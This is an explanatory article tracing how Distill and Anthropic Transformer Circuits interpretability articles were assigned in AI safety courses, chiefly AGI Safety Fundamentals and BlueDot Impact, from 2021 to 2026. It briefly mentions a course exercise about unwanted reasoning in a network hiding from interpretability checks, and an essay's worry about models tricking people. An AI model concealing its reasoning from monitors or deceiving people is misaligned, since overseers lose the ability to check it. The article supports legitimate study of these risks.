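# Distill and Transformer Circuits Articles on AI Safety and University Reading Lists

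## Which articles are these, and how can their place on a reading list be measured?

Mechanistic interpretability is the part of machine learning research that tries to work out what computation a trained neural network performs from its internal numbers. People who want to work on AI safety often meet the subject through the reading list of a fellowship (a discussion programme), a programming bootcamp or a university course. Many of the interpretability texts on these lists come from two websites. Distill is an online journal of interactive machine learning articles that has been on hiatus since 2021. The Transformer Circuits Thread is where the interpretability team of the AI company Anthropic has published its long articles since December 2021.

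### From Distill to the Transformer Circuits Thread

Distill's editors formally launched the journal in 2017, after running it informally for some months. They believed that researchers produced too few good explanations and interactive diagrams because nobody counted these as real publications, and that a journal could earn authors credit for them. The articles were web pages with interactive diagrams, and some linked to notebooks where readers could rerun the code in a browser. After a year, Distill (2018) reported twelve papers and more than a million readers. The volunteer editors also coached authors, which could take 20 to 80 hours per article.

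That load helped end the journal's regular operation. On 2 July 2021 Distill (2021) announced a one-year break that might become indefinite. The editors described burnout and the strain of mentoring authors whose work they then had to accept or reject. They had also stopped believing in the original theory, because in their experience open-minded institutions took good articles seriously wherever they appeared, and conservative ones were not persuaded. They now thought most authors would do better to publish on their own websites. In June 2026 Distill's index still listed only two articles above the hiatus notice, both on graph neural networks. The Distill articles that recur on AI safety lists therefore all date from 2017 to 2021, and all concern models that process images.

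The most influential group of these articles appeared as a "thread", a format for short, early-stage articles with expert commentary. For the Circuits thread, Distill invited contributors to go through one image classifier, InceptionV1, neuron by neuron, although the network has about 10,000 neurons. Nine articles came out between March 2020 and April 2021, beginning with *Zoom In*, by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020). The editors asked readers to treat the contents as exploratory research, but course organisers later assigned some of this material as introductory reading.

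On the home page of the successor site, Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the team explains that it would once have submitted to Distill but built a website because the journal was on hiatus. The first long article, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), appeared on 22 December 2021. It extended the circuits approach from image classifiers to transformers, the type of network behind today's language models.

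The two venues share some people, though fewer than their similar style suggests. *Zoom In* has six authors, and only Chris Olah, who helped draft the hiatus notice, is also an author of the 2021 framework article. Four of his co-authors on that article appear in the acknowledgements of *Zoom In*. Shan Carter, another of the six, shares a byline with Olah in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024).

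The Thread is one company's outlet. It publishes full papers, exercises, rough video talks, short regular updates and informal notes, including a June 2022 essay on interpretable bases that courses also assign. Like Distill, it generally publishes web pages rather than PDFs. When *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* and a companion paper came out in March 2025, the software developer Simon Willison was delighted to find inline interactive diagrams in them (Willison (2025), in *27th March 2025*). The site was still active in July 2026, when its feed, relayed by RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, included a new article on what Claude, Anthropic's model, can report about its own internal representations.

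### The concepts the articles teach

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, called activations, using weights learned in training that determine how much each incoming number counts. Each entry in the list is a neuron. The early Distill articles were about how to see what a neuron responds to. *Feature Visualization* (2017), by Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert, starts with an image of random noise and changes it step by step so that a chosen neuron activates more strongly. Without constraints, this produces an optical illusion full of high-frequency noise, and much of the article is about how to prevent that. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) combines the resulting pictures with attribution, an estimate of how much each part of the network contributed to an output. A user can then see,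 for example, that a detector for floppy ears pushed the network towards "labrador retriever". *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) builds a map from a million images by running them through InceptionV1, taking one set of activations from each, and arranging these so that similar ones lie close together. It then divides the map into a grid and draws a picture for each cell. The article uses the map to explain why pasting a baseball into a photograph can change the network's answer from "grey whale" to "great white shark".

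A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents internally. Olah and colleagues identify it with a direction in a layer's activations, meaning a weighted combination of neurons or a single neuron. Their main example is the curve detector, a neuron that fires for curved edges of a certain size and orientation. Other neurons detect such curves in the other orientations.

A *circuit* is a set of features and the weights that connect them. For example, InceptionV1 has a neuron for cars in one of its middle layers. The neuron's incoming weights show that it fires when earlier neurons have detected windows at the top of a patch of the image and wheels at the bottom.

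*Superposition* is the storing of more features than a layer has dimensions, so that features overlap. In the layer after the car neuron, InceptionV1 has no pure car detector and instead spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. For example, a layer of two neurons can store three features as arrows of length 1 at 120 degrees to each other. When one feature is present, the reading along its own arrow is 1 and the reading along each of the others is −½, which a cut-off at zero removes. When two are present, each reads only ½. This arrangement saves neurons and is accurate as long as the features seldom occur together, as with cars and dogs.

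Superposition makes the network harder to study. *Feature Visualization* had already shown a neuron that responds to both animal faces and car bodies, and Olah and colleagues used the same neuron in 2020 as an example of a "polysemantic" neuron, one with several unrelated meanings. If two neurons with five meanings each are connected, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible links.

A transformer converts each token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of numbers, and every layer adds its output to those numbers. The running total is called the *residual stream*. Elhage and colleagues treat it as a communication channel because layers can pass information to one another only through it. A model with no layers can only predict the next token from the current one, for instance "Obama" after "Barack". With two layers of attention heads, the components that move information between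 tokens, a model can also continue sequences that appeared earlier in the text. A head in the first layer adds to each position a record of the token before it. A head in the second layer, called an *induction head*, uses these records to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. If "Ms Okafor" has appeared once, the model can predict "Okafor" after the next "Ms". Anthropic's *In-Context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) explores the hypothesis that induction heads are the main mechanism by which language models learn from their prompts.

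In 2021 the team had no method for extracting features from superposition, so it described attention heads through the eigenvalues of matrix products. Olah recalls this in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), where he restates the older results in terms of features. Features can now be extracted with a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that learns to reconstruct a model's activations from a much longer list of features, under a penalty that keeps all but a few of them at zero for any one input. The same update describes a sparse autoencoder that Simon and Zou trained on a model of protein sequences. One of its features fired on a pattern found in certain enzymes, and also on a protein that a standard database did not list as having the pattern. A second database confirmed that the protein has it. Sparse autoencoders were the standard method for decomposing activations into features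 by mid-2024, according to *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024).

### The three claims of *Zoom In*

Most later articles take for granted some version of three claims that Olah and colleagues set out in 2020:

1. Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks. They correspond to directions, and researchers can study and understand them rigorously.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can also study and understand rigorously.
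3. Universality: similar features and circuits form across different models and tasks.

The support for the three claims is uneven. "Zoom In" gives seven arguments for curve detectors. For example, the neurons respond as expected to synthetic curves, and when the team set a curve detector's weights by hand, following their own account of how it works, the result behaved much like the original. The second claim rests on a few worked circuits in one image classifier, but it is easy to test, since anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing a weight. Universality has the weakest support. The evidence, which "Zoom In" calls anecdotal, is that the team had seen a couple of low-level features recur in several image models, including AlexNet and VGG19.

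"Zoom In" calls its claims speculative and compares them to the three statements about cells that Theodor Schwann made in 1839, the last of which turned out to be badly wrong. A course that assigns the essay as a statement of what is known teaches something different from one that assigns it as a research programme, but the title on a reading list doesn't show which use the course makes of it.

### The articles in order

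The table gives the articles that recur on lists. *Multimodal Neurons* was Distill's last stand-alone interpretability article before the hiatus.

| Date | Article | Venue | What a reader learns from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2017 | *Feature Visualization* | Distill | How to generate images that show what a neuron responds to |
| Mar 2018 | *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* | Distill | How to combine such images with attribution in one interface |
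| Mar 2019 | *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* | Distill | How to map what a whole layer represents |
| Mar 2020 | *Zoom In* | Distill | Features, circuits, universality, and a first account of superposition |
| Mar 2020 to Apr 2021 | Circuits thread | Distill | Detailed case studies of neurons and weights, mostly in InceptionV1 |
| Mar 2021 | *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* | Distill | That one neuron can respond to a concept in several forms, such as a "Spider-Man" neuron that reacts to pictures and to the written word |
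| Dec 2021 | *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* | Thread | The residual stream, and how to take apart attention heads in very small models |
| Mar 2022 | *In-Context Learning and Induction Heads* | Thread | How a small circuit might explain learning from the prompt |
| Jun 2022 | *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* | Thread | The intuitions behind reverse engineering, in an informal note |
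| Sep 2022 | *Toy Models of Superposition* | Thread | How polysemantic neurons arise, in models small enough to understand fully |
| Oct 2023 | *Towards Monosemanticity* | Thread | How a sparse autoencoder extracts features from a one-layer transformer |
| May 2024 | *Scaling Monosemanticity* | Thread | The same method on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with some features relevant to safety |
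| Mar 2025 | *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* | Thread | What happens inside Claude 3.5 Haiku on particular prompts, for example the same prompt in three languages |

The articles mostly build on one another in order of publication. The sparse autoencoder papers address a problem that *Zoom In* named and *Toy Models* analyses, so a reading list that begins in 2023 has to introduce that problem through another source.

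### Reading a reading list

An article's presence on a reading list shows little by itself. The most important detail is whether it is listed as core or further reading. Organisers expect participants to read core texts before or during the session, but they don't expect them to read texts under "further reading", which are easy to add. A count that combines the two will overstate the reach of famous articles, because those are the ones people add as extras.

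An article's place in the week's reading also matters, as does whether students are assigned all of it. For example, *Formulation* (Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii, 2024), the notes for a course session on 4 October 2024 at the Bau Lab, an interpretability research group, covers three papers. The first is a recent primer on transformer language models, which sets the notation, and students need only the part before its third section. The second is the 2021 framework article, the source of the basic ideas, and the third extends the analysis to parts of the transformer that the framework leaves out. One discussion question is whether the framework's intuitive style or the primer's concreteness makes for better reading. A simple count of assigned articles would include the framework but not show that the instructors no longer relied on it to introduce its own subject.

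Some lists also give the number of minutes a reading should take. Comparing that time with the length of the text shows how closely the organisers want people to read it. If they allowed twenty minutes for "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits", which is long and full of algebra, they would in effect be asking people to skim it.

Each link needs checking. A link to the Circuits thread leads to nine articles, so it should not be counted as an assignment of *Zoom In* alone. *Multimodal Neurons* exists both as the Distill article and as a shorter announcement by OpenAI, where the research took place. An article or video that retells the research for newcomers counts as an explainer, even when it follows the original closely.

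Every observation also needs the date of the snapshot, or saved copy, it is based on. The reading list for Stanford University's *Applied Physics 293 Explainable AI*, for instance, is a Google Doc, which its owners can change at any time without a visitor noticing. A course's start date does not show when a particular reading was added to its list.

The main weakness of this evidence is that it depends on snapshots. Organisers tend to overwrite last year's list with this year's, and an old version survives only if a web archive saved it or somebody copied it into a forum post. Large, well-linked programmes in English have probably left the fullest record. Other courses may have left only a trace. For example, a Uruguayan university's course site links to *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* with a short description, but gives no week, status or year. Little can be concluded from that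 entry except that somebody thought the article useful for a course.

An assignment also does not prove that anyone did the reading. In 2018 Distill reported that about 3 per cent of those who viewed articles with linked notebooks had opened one, which gives some idea of how far interest can fall even among people who arrive by choice. Opening a notebook is a bigger step than reading a page, and these readers were not students preparing for a session, so the figure does not apply to courses. Still, a reading list is much better evidence of what organisers wanted newcomers to know than of what newcomers learned.

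A reading list is evidence only about its own course. Estimating the share of all AI safety courses that assign *Zoom In* would require a systematic count over a known set of syllabi, and it is unclear whether anyone has done one.

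## What did AGI Safety Fundamentals assign between 2021 and 2023?

AGI Safety Fundamentals was an online discussion course about the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. EA Cambridge, a local effective altruism group, started it in early 2021. Richard Ngo, then a PhD student at Cambridge, chose the readings. BlueDot Impact, which grew out of EA Cambridge, later took over the course. Other groups reused Ngo's list, so it also reached people who never enrolled. In October 2023 the Centre for Effective Altruism still referred organisers to the list, and to a version for groups that preferred to do all the reading in a single two-hour session.

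### Who took the course

Before the course existed, Cambridge had a reading group on AI safety papers. Newcomers couldn't follow the discussion and didn't return, while the regulars kept having to explain the same basic ideas. In November 2020, Ngo offered to put together a structured introduction. From January to March 2021, he and Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, each led a trial group of five people who ran their own AI safety groups.

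The second round, in summer 2021, was far larger. More than 250 people applied, and the organisers accepted 168 and found 28 facilitators. Participants read for about two hours a week and then met for an hour and a half in groups of about five. Around 120 attended at least three-quarters of the discussions. The 83 who completed the final survey had a median age of 24 and spent an average of 4.8 hours a week on the course, including discussions.

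The organisers expected people with a background in mathematics, computer science or machine learning to get the most out of the course, but they didn't require any knowledge of machine learning. An optional opening week introduced neural networks. For the late 2022 version, Ngo asked only for "some fluency in basic statistics and mathematical notation". *Zoom In* came in week 6, so some of its readers may have learned what an artificial neuron was only six weeks earlier.

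The 2021 survey also offers rare evidence of how widely the optional readings were read. Before the programme began, the 15 facilitators who answered had read, on average, 68 per cent of the core readings but only 38 per cent of the optional ones. Ngo may have made the best-known texts core, which would explain part of the gap. Still, even people who knew the field well enough to lead discussions had, on average, not read most of the optional list. One participant reported finishing all the core readings and 90 per cent of the optional ones, and spent 85 hours on the course, including a project. The average participant spent about 34 hours on the seven weeks of discussions.

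### Why Ngo used existing texts

An earlier attempt at an AI safety course, Road to AI Safety Excellence (RAISE), set out to write its own material. According to LessWrong's *Road to AI Safety Excellence*, it was the project of a forum user called toonalfrink, who wanted to bring more researchers into the field. The founder's *RAISE post-mortem* describes about two years of work. More than 80 people volunteered to help write the course, but most did not turn up consistently, so the project gradually moved to paying writers. At its largest, it had the equivalent of about four full-time staff. It stopped in June 2019, after one funder declined to continue its support and another rejected an application.

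In November 2021 RAISE's founder added a note saying that AGI Safety Fundamentals looked likely to succeed where RAISE had failed. The founder concluded that the Cambridge organisers had an easier task because they used existing texts, which made a course "orders of magnitude easier" to produce. The founder was surprised that more money or more senior staff did not explain the difference.

This explanation is probably too simple. By its founder's account, RAISE never had more than two months' money during its first year. The founder also began with little technical understanding of AI safety and no contacts among funders. Ngo, by contrast, knew the literature and had someone else to run the programme. Many people were also in lockdown when applications opened for the second round. Still, the choice of existing texts helps explain how such a small team could start a course within two months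 of first discussing it.

Ngo chose existing readings because he had no time to write many new texts and was copying the format of the reading courses that effective altruism groups already ran at universities. He picked what he thought would have helped his past self. Filan (2022) interviewed him for *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* while the third cohort was under way. Ngo said he wanted to make the core ideas of alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, as accessible as possible, and he called the readings "pretty carefully curated".

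The course depended on what other people had written, and Ngo complained to Filan that few explanations of the alignment problem were short, accessible, compelling and aimed at people who knew machine learning. He filled some of the gaps with his own introduction to machine learning and parts of his long essay *AGI safety from first principles*. In several other places he assigned a blog post about a machine learning paper and left the paper itself to those with a strong technical background.

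Ngo needed fewer substitutes for the original articles on interpretability. Distill had asked for clear explanations from the start, so he assigned *Feature Visualization* and *Zoom In* in full.

### From the optional list to the first reading

The table shows where each article appeared in the reading lists, with Ngo's estimate of the reading time where he gave one. The October 2021 column covers only core readings. A dash means the article is not on the list.

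| Reading | Adapted early list, about spring 2021 | October 2021 | Late 2022 | 2023 web page | Alignment 201 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger's summary of Chris Olah's views | Core | Core, 25 min | Optional, 20 min | Optional | – |
| *Zoom In* | Optional | Core, 35 min | Core, 35 min | Core | – |
| *Feature Visualization* | – | – | Core, 20 min | Optional | – |
| Circuits thread | – | – | Optional | Optional | – |
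| *A Mathematical Framework* | Not yet published | Not yet published | Optional, 90 min | Optional | Optional |
| Olah's essay on interpretable bases | Not yet published | Not yet published | Core, 10 min | – | – |
| *Toy Models of Superposition* | Not yet published | Not yet published | Optional, 60 min for excerpts | Core, and again as optional | Core |

Four other well-known articles available by late 2022 do not appear in any of these interpretability weeks: *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, the activation atlas article, *Multimodal Neurons* and the paper on induction heads.

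It is unclear whether a copy of the first curriculum survives. The nearest thing to it is an undated *Technical AI Safety Reading List*, adapted from EA Cambridge's syllabus. It links to a podcast episode of 17 February 2021, so it can't be an exact copy of the list the trial groups started with in January. It seems to predate the autumn of 2021, because one of its required readings is an essay on whether people will build goal-directed agents, which Ngo had made optional by then. The compilers probably made changes of their own too, since two consecutive weeks on threat models have the same introduction and exercises, which looks like one week split in two.

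On this early list, interpretability is part of a week called "Other paradigms for safety work". Participants had to read an essay on agents that are part of the world they reason about, half of a paper on open-ended AI, and a 2019 post in which Hubinger summarises Olah's views on AGI safety. *Zoom In* was one of five optional readings. If the copy is accurate here, the course at first required an explainer on why interpretability might help with safety but made the research itself optional.

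Ngo posted a revised curriculum on 20 October 2021. The date appears among the links on the page of *AI Governance Course*, which announced a sister programme. Interpretability still shared a week with another topic, now the work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which was trying to describe the relation between an AI and its environment in rigorous mathematics. *Zoom In* had become the first core reading and, at 35 minutes, was the longest. Hubinger's summary came next, followed by 55 minutes of reading on MIRI, for a total of 115 minutes that week.

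Interpretability and MIRI's mathematics have little to do with each other, but Ngo said he paired them because both were attempts to shift "the paradigm" of AI research. Neither would have fitted into the previous two weeks, which covered ways of training AI on human data and human judgements. Ngo had an hour for interpretability and filled it with texts by or about Olah. A participant who read only the core texts would have learned about Olah's research programme and his reasons for it, but nothing about the approaches of other interpretability researchers.

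The October list may differ slightly from what participants read in January 2022, because Ngo kept revising it until shortly before the course started. Ngo replaced one of the required readings after a former participant objected that they now assumed AGI would have goals.

### A week of its own

By late 2022, week 6 was devoted entirely to interpretability. The core readings follow the subject's growth, from single neurons in *Feature Visualization* to circuits in *Zoom In* to Olah's essay on interpretable bases. The last two texts come from other research groups. One is a blog post about ROME, a method for locating a fact inside a GPT language model and editing the weights that store it. The other is the opening part of a study that traces how human chess concepts develop in AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. Hubinger's summary had moved to the further readings.

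Olah was the first author of the first three texts, which accounted for 65 of the 95 minutes of core reading. The course now covered more of the field, but most of the required reading still came from the same source. It was also mostly about older kinds of model. Only the ROME post in that week's core list dealt specifically with a language model, although participants had spent week 4 reading about how OpenAI trained its language models to follow instructions.

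Ngo listed *A Mathematical Framework* as further reading, with a link to the accompanying videos, and estimated that reading it in depth would take 90 minutes. Participants were supposed to spend about two hours a week on the core readings and one exercise combined, so this article alone would have taken up most of that time. Even the excerpts he chose from *Toy Models* would have taken half of it. They included everything before the section on learning dynamics, plus a later section on what superposition means for the larger aim of making AI safe.

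The discussion prompts for *Zoom In* treat its three claims as speculation, as the article itself does. Ngo asked participants whether the article's results had surprised them, and then, "Do you believe the Circuits hypothesis?" He also asked what would follow if it were true, and "How might it be false?" A second prompt was about how compelling they found Olah's comparison between interpretability and reverse engineering a computer program, and what evidence would change their minds.

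However, participants had little to base an answer on. None of the core readings argues against the claims. The ROME post and the AlphaZero study use other methods and were not designed to test them. *Toy Models* would have helped most because it examines when superposition occurs, but it was optional. A sceptical participant would have had to rely on general knowledge or the facilitator.

Participants also chose one of two exercises. The first was about a possible safety use of interpretability, in which researchers detect an unwanted kind of thinking in a network and train the network to avoid it. The same thinking might then spread across the network in a form they could no longer see. Participants had to invent a simple example and design an experiment to reveal whether this had happened. For the second exercise, they had to name two ways in which studying artificial networks is easier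 than studying brains and two ways in which it is harder. This exercise was already on the adapted early list in almost the same words.

Neither exercise involved looking inside a network, since the course did not aim to teach programming. It is also unclear how many people did them. In the summer of 2021, participants rated the exercises 5.7 out of 10 and the readings 7.5, and some skipped the exercises because facilitators never mentioned them.

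### Two routes through the 2023 version

For 2023, the web page BlueDot Impact's *Unit 6* divides the subject into mechanistic interpretability, which starts from individual neurons, and "concept-based" interpretability, which looks for human concepts in a network's activations. BlueDot admits that the second term is not in wide use. The page has five core readings, for which BlueDot allowed two hours:

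1. *Zoom In*
2. *Toy Models of Superposition*
3. A 2016 paper on linear probes, simple classifiers that researchers train on a layer's activations to test whether the layer contains some piece of information
4. A paper on finding out whether a language model believes a statement
5. The ROME paper

*Feature Visualization* and the AlphaZero study are among the optional readings. Olah's essay on bases has disappeared.

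The page lists *Toy Models* twice, once as core and once as optional, which could mislead anyone counting assignments. The optional entry repeats Ngo's 2022 instruction about which sections to read, and most of the entries around it also come from his old list. BlueDot probably moved the paper to the core list and forgot to delete the earlier entry. The core entry doesn't specify sections, so it is unclear whether participants had to read the whole paper.

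The other defect is in the fourth core reading, where BlueDot's page almost certainly gives the wrong title. The title belongs to a paper on testing language models with questions that other models have written, but the description is of a method for identifying what a model believes without giving it any correct answers. Collin Burns and colleagues developed such a method in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, and the page mentions Burns in its learning goals and in the entry on probes. Reynolds, a facilitator, lists the Burns paper for that week in *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)* and has no paper on model-written questions.

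Reynolds had taken the course in 2021 and led groups in 2022 and 2023. The list in that summary also makes it less certain when *Feature Visualization* stopped being a core reading, because the article comes first in the interpretability week, without the "Optional" label that Reynolds puts on some other texts. A participant's blog from April 2023, *Artificial General Intelligence Safety Fundamentals Notes*, also lists *Feature Visualization* before *Zoom In*. The blogger copied BlueDot's definition of mechanistic interpretability word for word, so they must have been working from some version of the unit.

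BlueDot's page describes *Feature Visualization* as a stepping stone to the circuits research "presented in the next reading", but the next entry is now the AlphaZero study. Most likely, *Feature Visualization* was still a core reading when the year began, and BlueDot later moved it to the optional list without changing the description.

In its entry for *Zoom In*, BlueDot still suggests that less technical readers start with *Feature Visualization*. It also offers them the AlphaZero study in place of the Burns paper. Reynolds marks both *Toy Models* and the Burns paper as "Advanced ML". The course therefore had two routes in practice. Beginners read *Feature Visualization*, *Zoom In*, the paper on probes, the AlphaZero study and ROME. More advanced groups replaced *Feature Visualization* and the AlphaZero study with *Toy Models* and the Burns paper.

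The reading times support this. Reynolds puts the week's reading at about 100 minutes. By Ngo's 2022 estimates, the beginners' texts take 85 minutes without the paper on probes, which leaves 15 for that paper. On the advanced route, *Zoom In* and the excerpts from *Toy Models* alone would take 95 minutes. *Zoom In* was therefore the only Distill or Transformer Circuits article that both groups had to read. Listing *Toy Models* simply as core in 2023 would overstate how many participants were supposed to read it.

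BlueDot also changed what it wanted participants to learn from *Zoom In*, which it now called "a cornerstone" of mechanistic interpretability. One learning goal was "Understand the circuits hypothesis (3 claims in the introduction to circuits post)." Others were to explain how researchers find circuits and to explain superposition. Ngo had asked people whether they believed the hypothesis, whereas a participant could meet BlueDot's goal by restating it.

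The curriculum left some room for doubt, since participants also had to compare mechanistic with concept-based interpretability and speculate about whether the mechanistic approach would extend to more abstract concepts. They could do so without asking whether the three claims are true, though facilitators were free to raise that question in the session.

The blog notes give some idea of what one reader took away. The blogger understood that *Feature Visualization* generates images, instead of only collecting photographs that excite a neuron, because generated images separate what makes the neuron fire from what merely tends to accompany it. The notes also describe three ways to keep such images free of noise, but the blogger did not understand the part about interpolation. The notes on *Zoom In* begin with its analogy to cell biology. The blogger was conscientious enough to write up every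 week in public, so the notes probably show more engagement than was typical.

### No Distill articles in Alignment 201

In 2022 Ngo also published Alignment 201, a follow-up curriculum for people who had finished the introductory one and had taken courses in deep learning and reinforcement learning, or had equivalent knowledge. He wanted it to prepare them to understand current research discussions. At first he meant it mainly for independent reading. He advised most people who planned to work on alignment to get considerably more machine learning experience before reading all of it, and warned them not to assume that researchers agreed on the value of any particular line of work.

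Its interpretability week, in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 4*, has six core readings and a time allowance of three hours and forty minutes, nearly twice that of the introductory unit. *Toy Models* comes first, followed by the Burns paper, an analysis of how a small network suddenly learns to generalise, a theoretical paper on neurons with several meanings, a study of the circuit that GPT-2 Small uses to work out who receives something in a sentence, and ROME. No Distill article is on the list. Ngo assumed that these readers already knew *Zoom In* from the first course, so its absence does not show that he had lost faith in it.

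The more surprising choice is *A Mathematical Framework*, which is optional here too. Readers at this level could follow its algebra, and it introduced the approach behind the required study of GPT-2 Small, which analyzes the same kind of attention heads. Another optional reading is a paper on whether different neural networks learn the same representations. This is the question behind universality, the least well-supported of the three claims in *Zoom In*. Participants in the introductory course had discussed that claim without any such paper on their reading list.

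## What took the articles' place in BlueDot's courses from 2024?

After the 2023 round, BlueDot next ran its alignment course in March 2024, under the name AI Alignment. Texts that explain the research to newcomers eventually took up most of the interpretability week. But participants in the March 2024 round probably had to read more from the Transformer Circuits Thread than any of BlueDot's earlier introductory groups.

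### The March 2024 session

Facilitators worked from BlueDot Impact's *Template Session Plan*, which sets aside half an hour for *Zoom In* and forty minutes for the articles on superposition. Participants first wrote down what they remembered about circuits, including the three claims. Then they paired up to explain how a feature that detects dog heads differs from a circuit that involves it, and how they would look for a "potted plant" feature in an image model. Evaluating whether the three claims are true is not part of the plan or of BlueDot's learning goals for 2023.

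After a break, the pairs turned to superposition. One task was to name two features that a language model would likely store in superposition and explain why. Participants also spent seven minutes browsing the features Anthropic had published with *Towards Monosemanticity*, looking for any that were interesting or that the researchers seemed to have misinterpreted. For both topics, the plan warns facilitators of a "particularly technically tricky area that confuses participants" and asks them to visit the pairs and help.

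Undated notes titled *Week 5 Mechanistic Interpretability*, apparently by a participant, have four headings: an introduction to the field, *Zoom In*, *Toy Models* and *Towards Monosemanticity*. March 2024 is the only known round of the full course in which interpretability came fifth, so all three research articles were probably core readings in that round.

*Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* (Jones, 2024) reports that participants rated the course's core readings 4.35 out of 5 on average. The introduction, *What is mechanistic interpretability?*, got only 3.7, tied for lowest with an article about the chip maker Nvidia. Some participants, especially in the less technical groups, found the week's readings quite difficult, while many others enjoyed the session for its technical depth. By the time Jones published these results in July, BlueDot had publicly asked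 for better introductions to the subject.

### A new introduction, then fewer originals

BlueDot also wrote its own *Introduction to Mechanistic Interpretability*, which covers features, circuits, universality, superposition and sparse autoencoders in fewer than 2,000 words. It describes the results of *Scaling Monosemanticity*, published in May 2024, as a recent breakthrough, so it probably dates from later that year.

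At first the explainer seems to have replaced only the unpopular introduction. In its *June 2024 alignment course updates*, BlueDot Impact announced an extra session on robustness and related topics, which pushed interpretability back to session 6. Another set of undated notes, also called *Introduction to Mechanistic Interpretability* and apparently from a participant in session 6, starts with the explainer and continues with the same three research articles as before.

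*AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (Jones, 2024) reports that session 6, which used that combination, had the highest-rated readings of the course but also drew the most complaints. Several participants found the readings very tricky, and more than one suggested spreading them over two sessions. BlueDot had also often underestimated how long technical texts would take to read.

BlueDot Impact's *Alignment participant user interviews* help to explain the problem. The participants, who had completed the June round's reading phase, counted BlueDot's own explainers among the best readings, and some wanted one for every week. Most used AI models to get through difficult texts, usually by uploading a paper and asking for simpler language. Their output sometimes included made-up claims, which participants discovered only in the discussion. Some of those who had to read *Toy Models* in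 2024 may therefore have relied on unreliable AI explanations.

*Toy Models* and *Towards Monosemanticity* later became optional. A copy of BlueDot Impact's *Mechanistic interpretability* from 1 April 2026 allows two hours for five core readings:

1. BlueDot's explainer
2. *Zoom In*
3. *Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander
4. *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*, a post on how the research might make AI safer
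5. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, a post that disputes most such arguments

The newest research article on the page is *Scaling Monosemanticity*, so BlueDot probably settled the list in late 2024 or early 2025 and has changed it little since. *Zoom In* is the only core reading left from 2023. *Toy Models*, the ROME paper and the Burns paper are among 21 optional texts. The page no longer lists the paper on linear probes or *Feature Visualization*, which BlueDot had already made optional in 2023. *A Mathematical Framework* is missing too.

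Alexander's Astral Codex Ten essay, *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, takes the place of *Towards Monosemanticity*, the article it explains. Alexander opens by complaining that AI is a black box. He wants to know whether a model is carrying out a task or tricking people into thinking so, and then presents the article as a first look inside.

Two posts about the purpose of interpretability now took up a large part of the week. *Mechanistic Interpretability*, the session notes of a student group that followed BlueDot's order, set aside 15 minutes for the explainer, 30 for *Zoom In* and 25 for Alexander's essay. If BlueDot's own estimates were similar, the two posts took up 50 of the 120 minutes. In 2023, all five core readings were research.

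Making an article optional came close to removing it from the course. Jones found that optional texts in the March 2024 round were rarely marked as read by more than 20 participants each. This finding excludes former core readings and texts that the exercises referred to. Others may have read the optional texts without marking them, but the interviews in the June round also suggest that few people did the optional reading.

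The table shows what happened to the articles from the two venues. The 2024 column is based on the session plan and the participants' notes. A dash means the article is not on the list.

| Article | AI Alignment, 2024 rounds | AI Alignment, copy of April 2026 | Fast-track, copy of December 2025 | Technical AI Safety, copies of April and July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Zoom In* | Core | Core, second of five | Core, last of four | – |
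| *Toy Models of Superposition* | Probably core | Optional | – | – |
| *Towards Monosemanticity* | Probably core | Optional | – | – |
| *In-Context Learning and Induction Heads* | Not known | Optional | – | – |
| *Multimodal Neurons* | Not known | Optional | – | – |
| *Scaling Monosemanticity* | Not known | Optional | – | Optional |
| *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* | Not yet published | – | – | Optional |

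BlueDot's public list gives only titles, so the entry for *Multimodal Neurons* may refer to either version of that article.

### *Zoom In* at the end of the fast-track

BlueDot also offered the alignment curriculum as a course over five consecutive days. AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Alignment Fast-Track* describes two hours of independent study each day, followed by a 90-minute discussion. The final round was due to start on 24 February 2025.

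BlueDot Impact's interpretability unit, *Understanding how AI systems "think"*, survives in a copy from 7 December 2025. Its four core readings are, in order, the explainer, the list of theories of impact, Alexander's essay and *Zoom In*. Participants had to read the case for interpretability, but the critique was optional here.

*Zoom In* had opened the interpretability week in 2023, but participants now reached it only after reading why the research might matter and what Anthropic had found in a language model. The readings took 100 minutes, leaving 20 minutes of the day's study time for exercises. Anyone who read in order and ran out of time would have missed *Zoom In*. In the interviews about the longer course, participants who read out of order usually started with whatever looked shortest or easiest, which would hardly have favoured *Zoom In* either.

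### Technical AI Safety

A newer BlueDot course, Technical AI Safety, has no Distill article on its interpretability reading lists. A participant's page, *Technical AI Safety*, dates the course to 2025. BlueDot was still advertising it on 27 November 2026. BlueDot Impact's page, also titled *Technical AI Safety*, describes it as a course for researchers, engineers and "high-potential people" early in their careers. That page lists mechanistic interpretability as a subject but gives no readings. The most recent reading list is from July.

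BlueDot Impact still had the twelve-unit outline of its AI Alignment course on its website on 2 May 2026, so a visitor could find two rather different introductions to interpretability there.

In the new course, interpretability is taught in the unit "Understanding AI". This was the third of six units on 11 March 2026, according to the outline in BlueDot Impact's *Detecting danger*. By 26 April it was the fourth, so participants now learn how to test a model's behaviour before learning how to look inside it.

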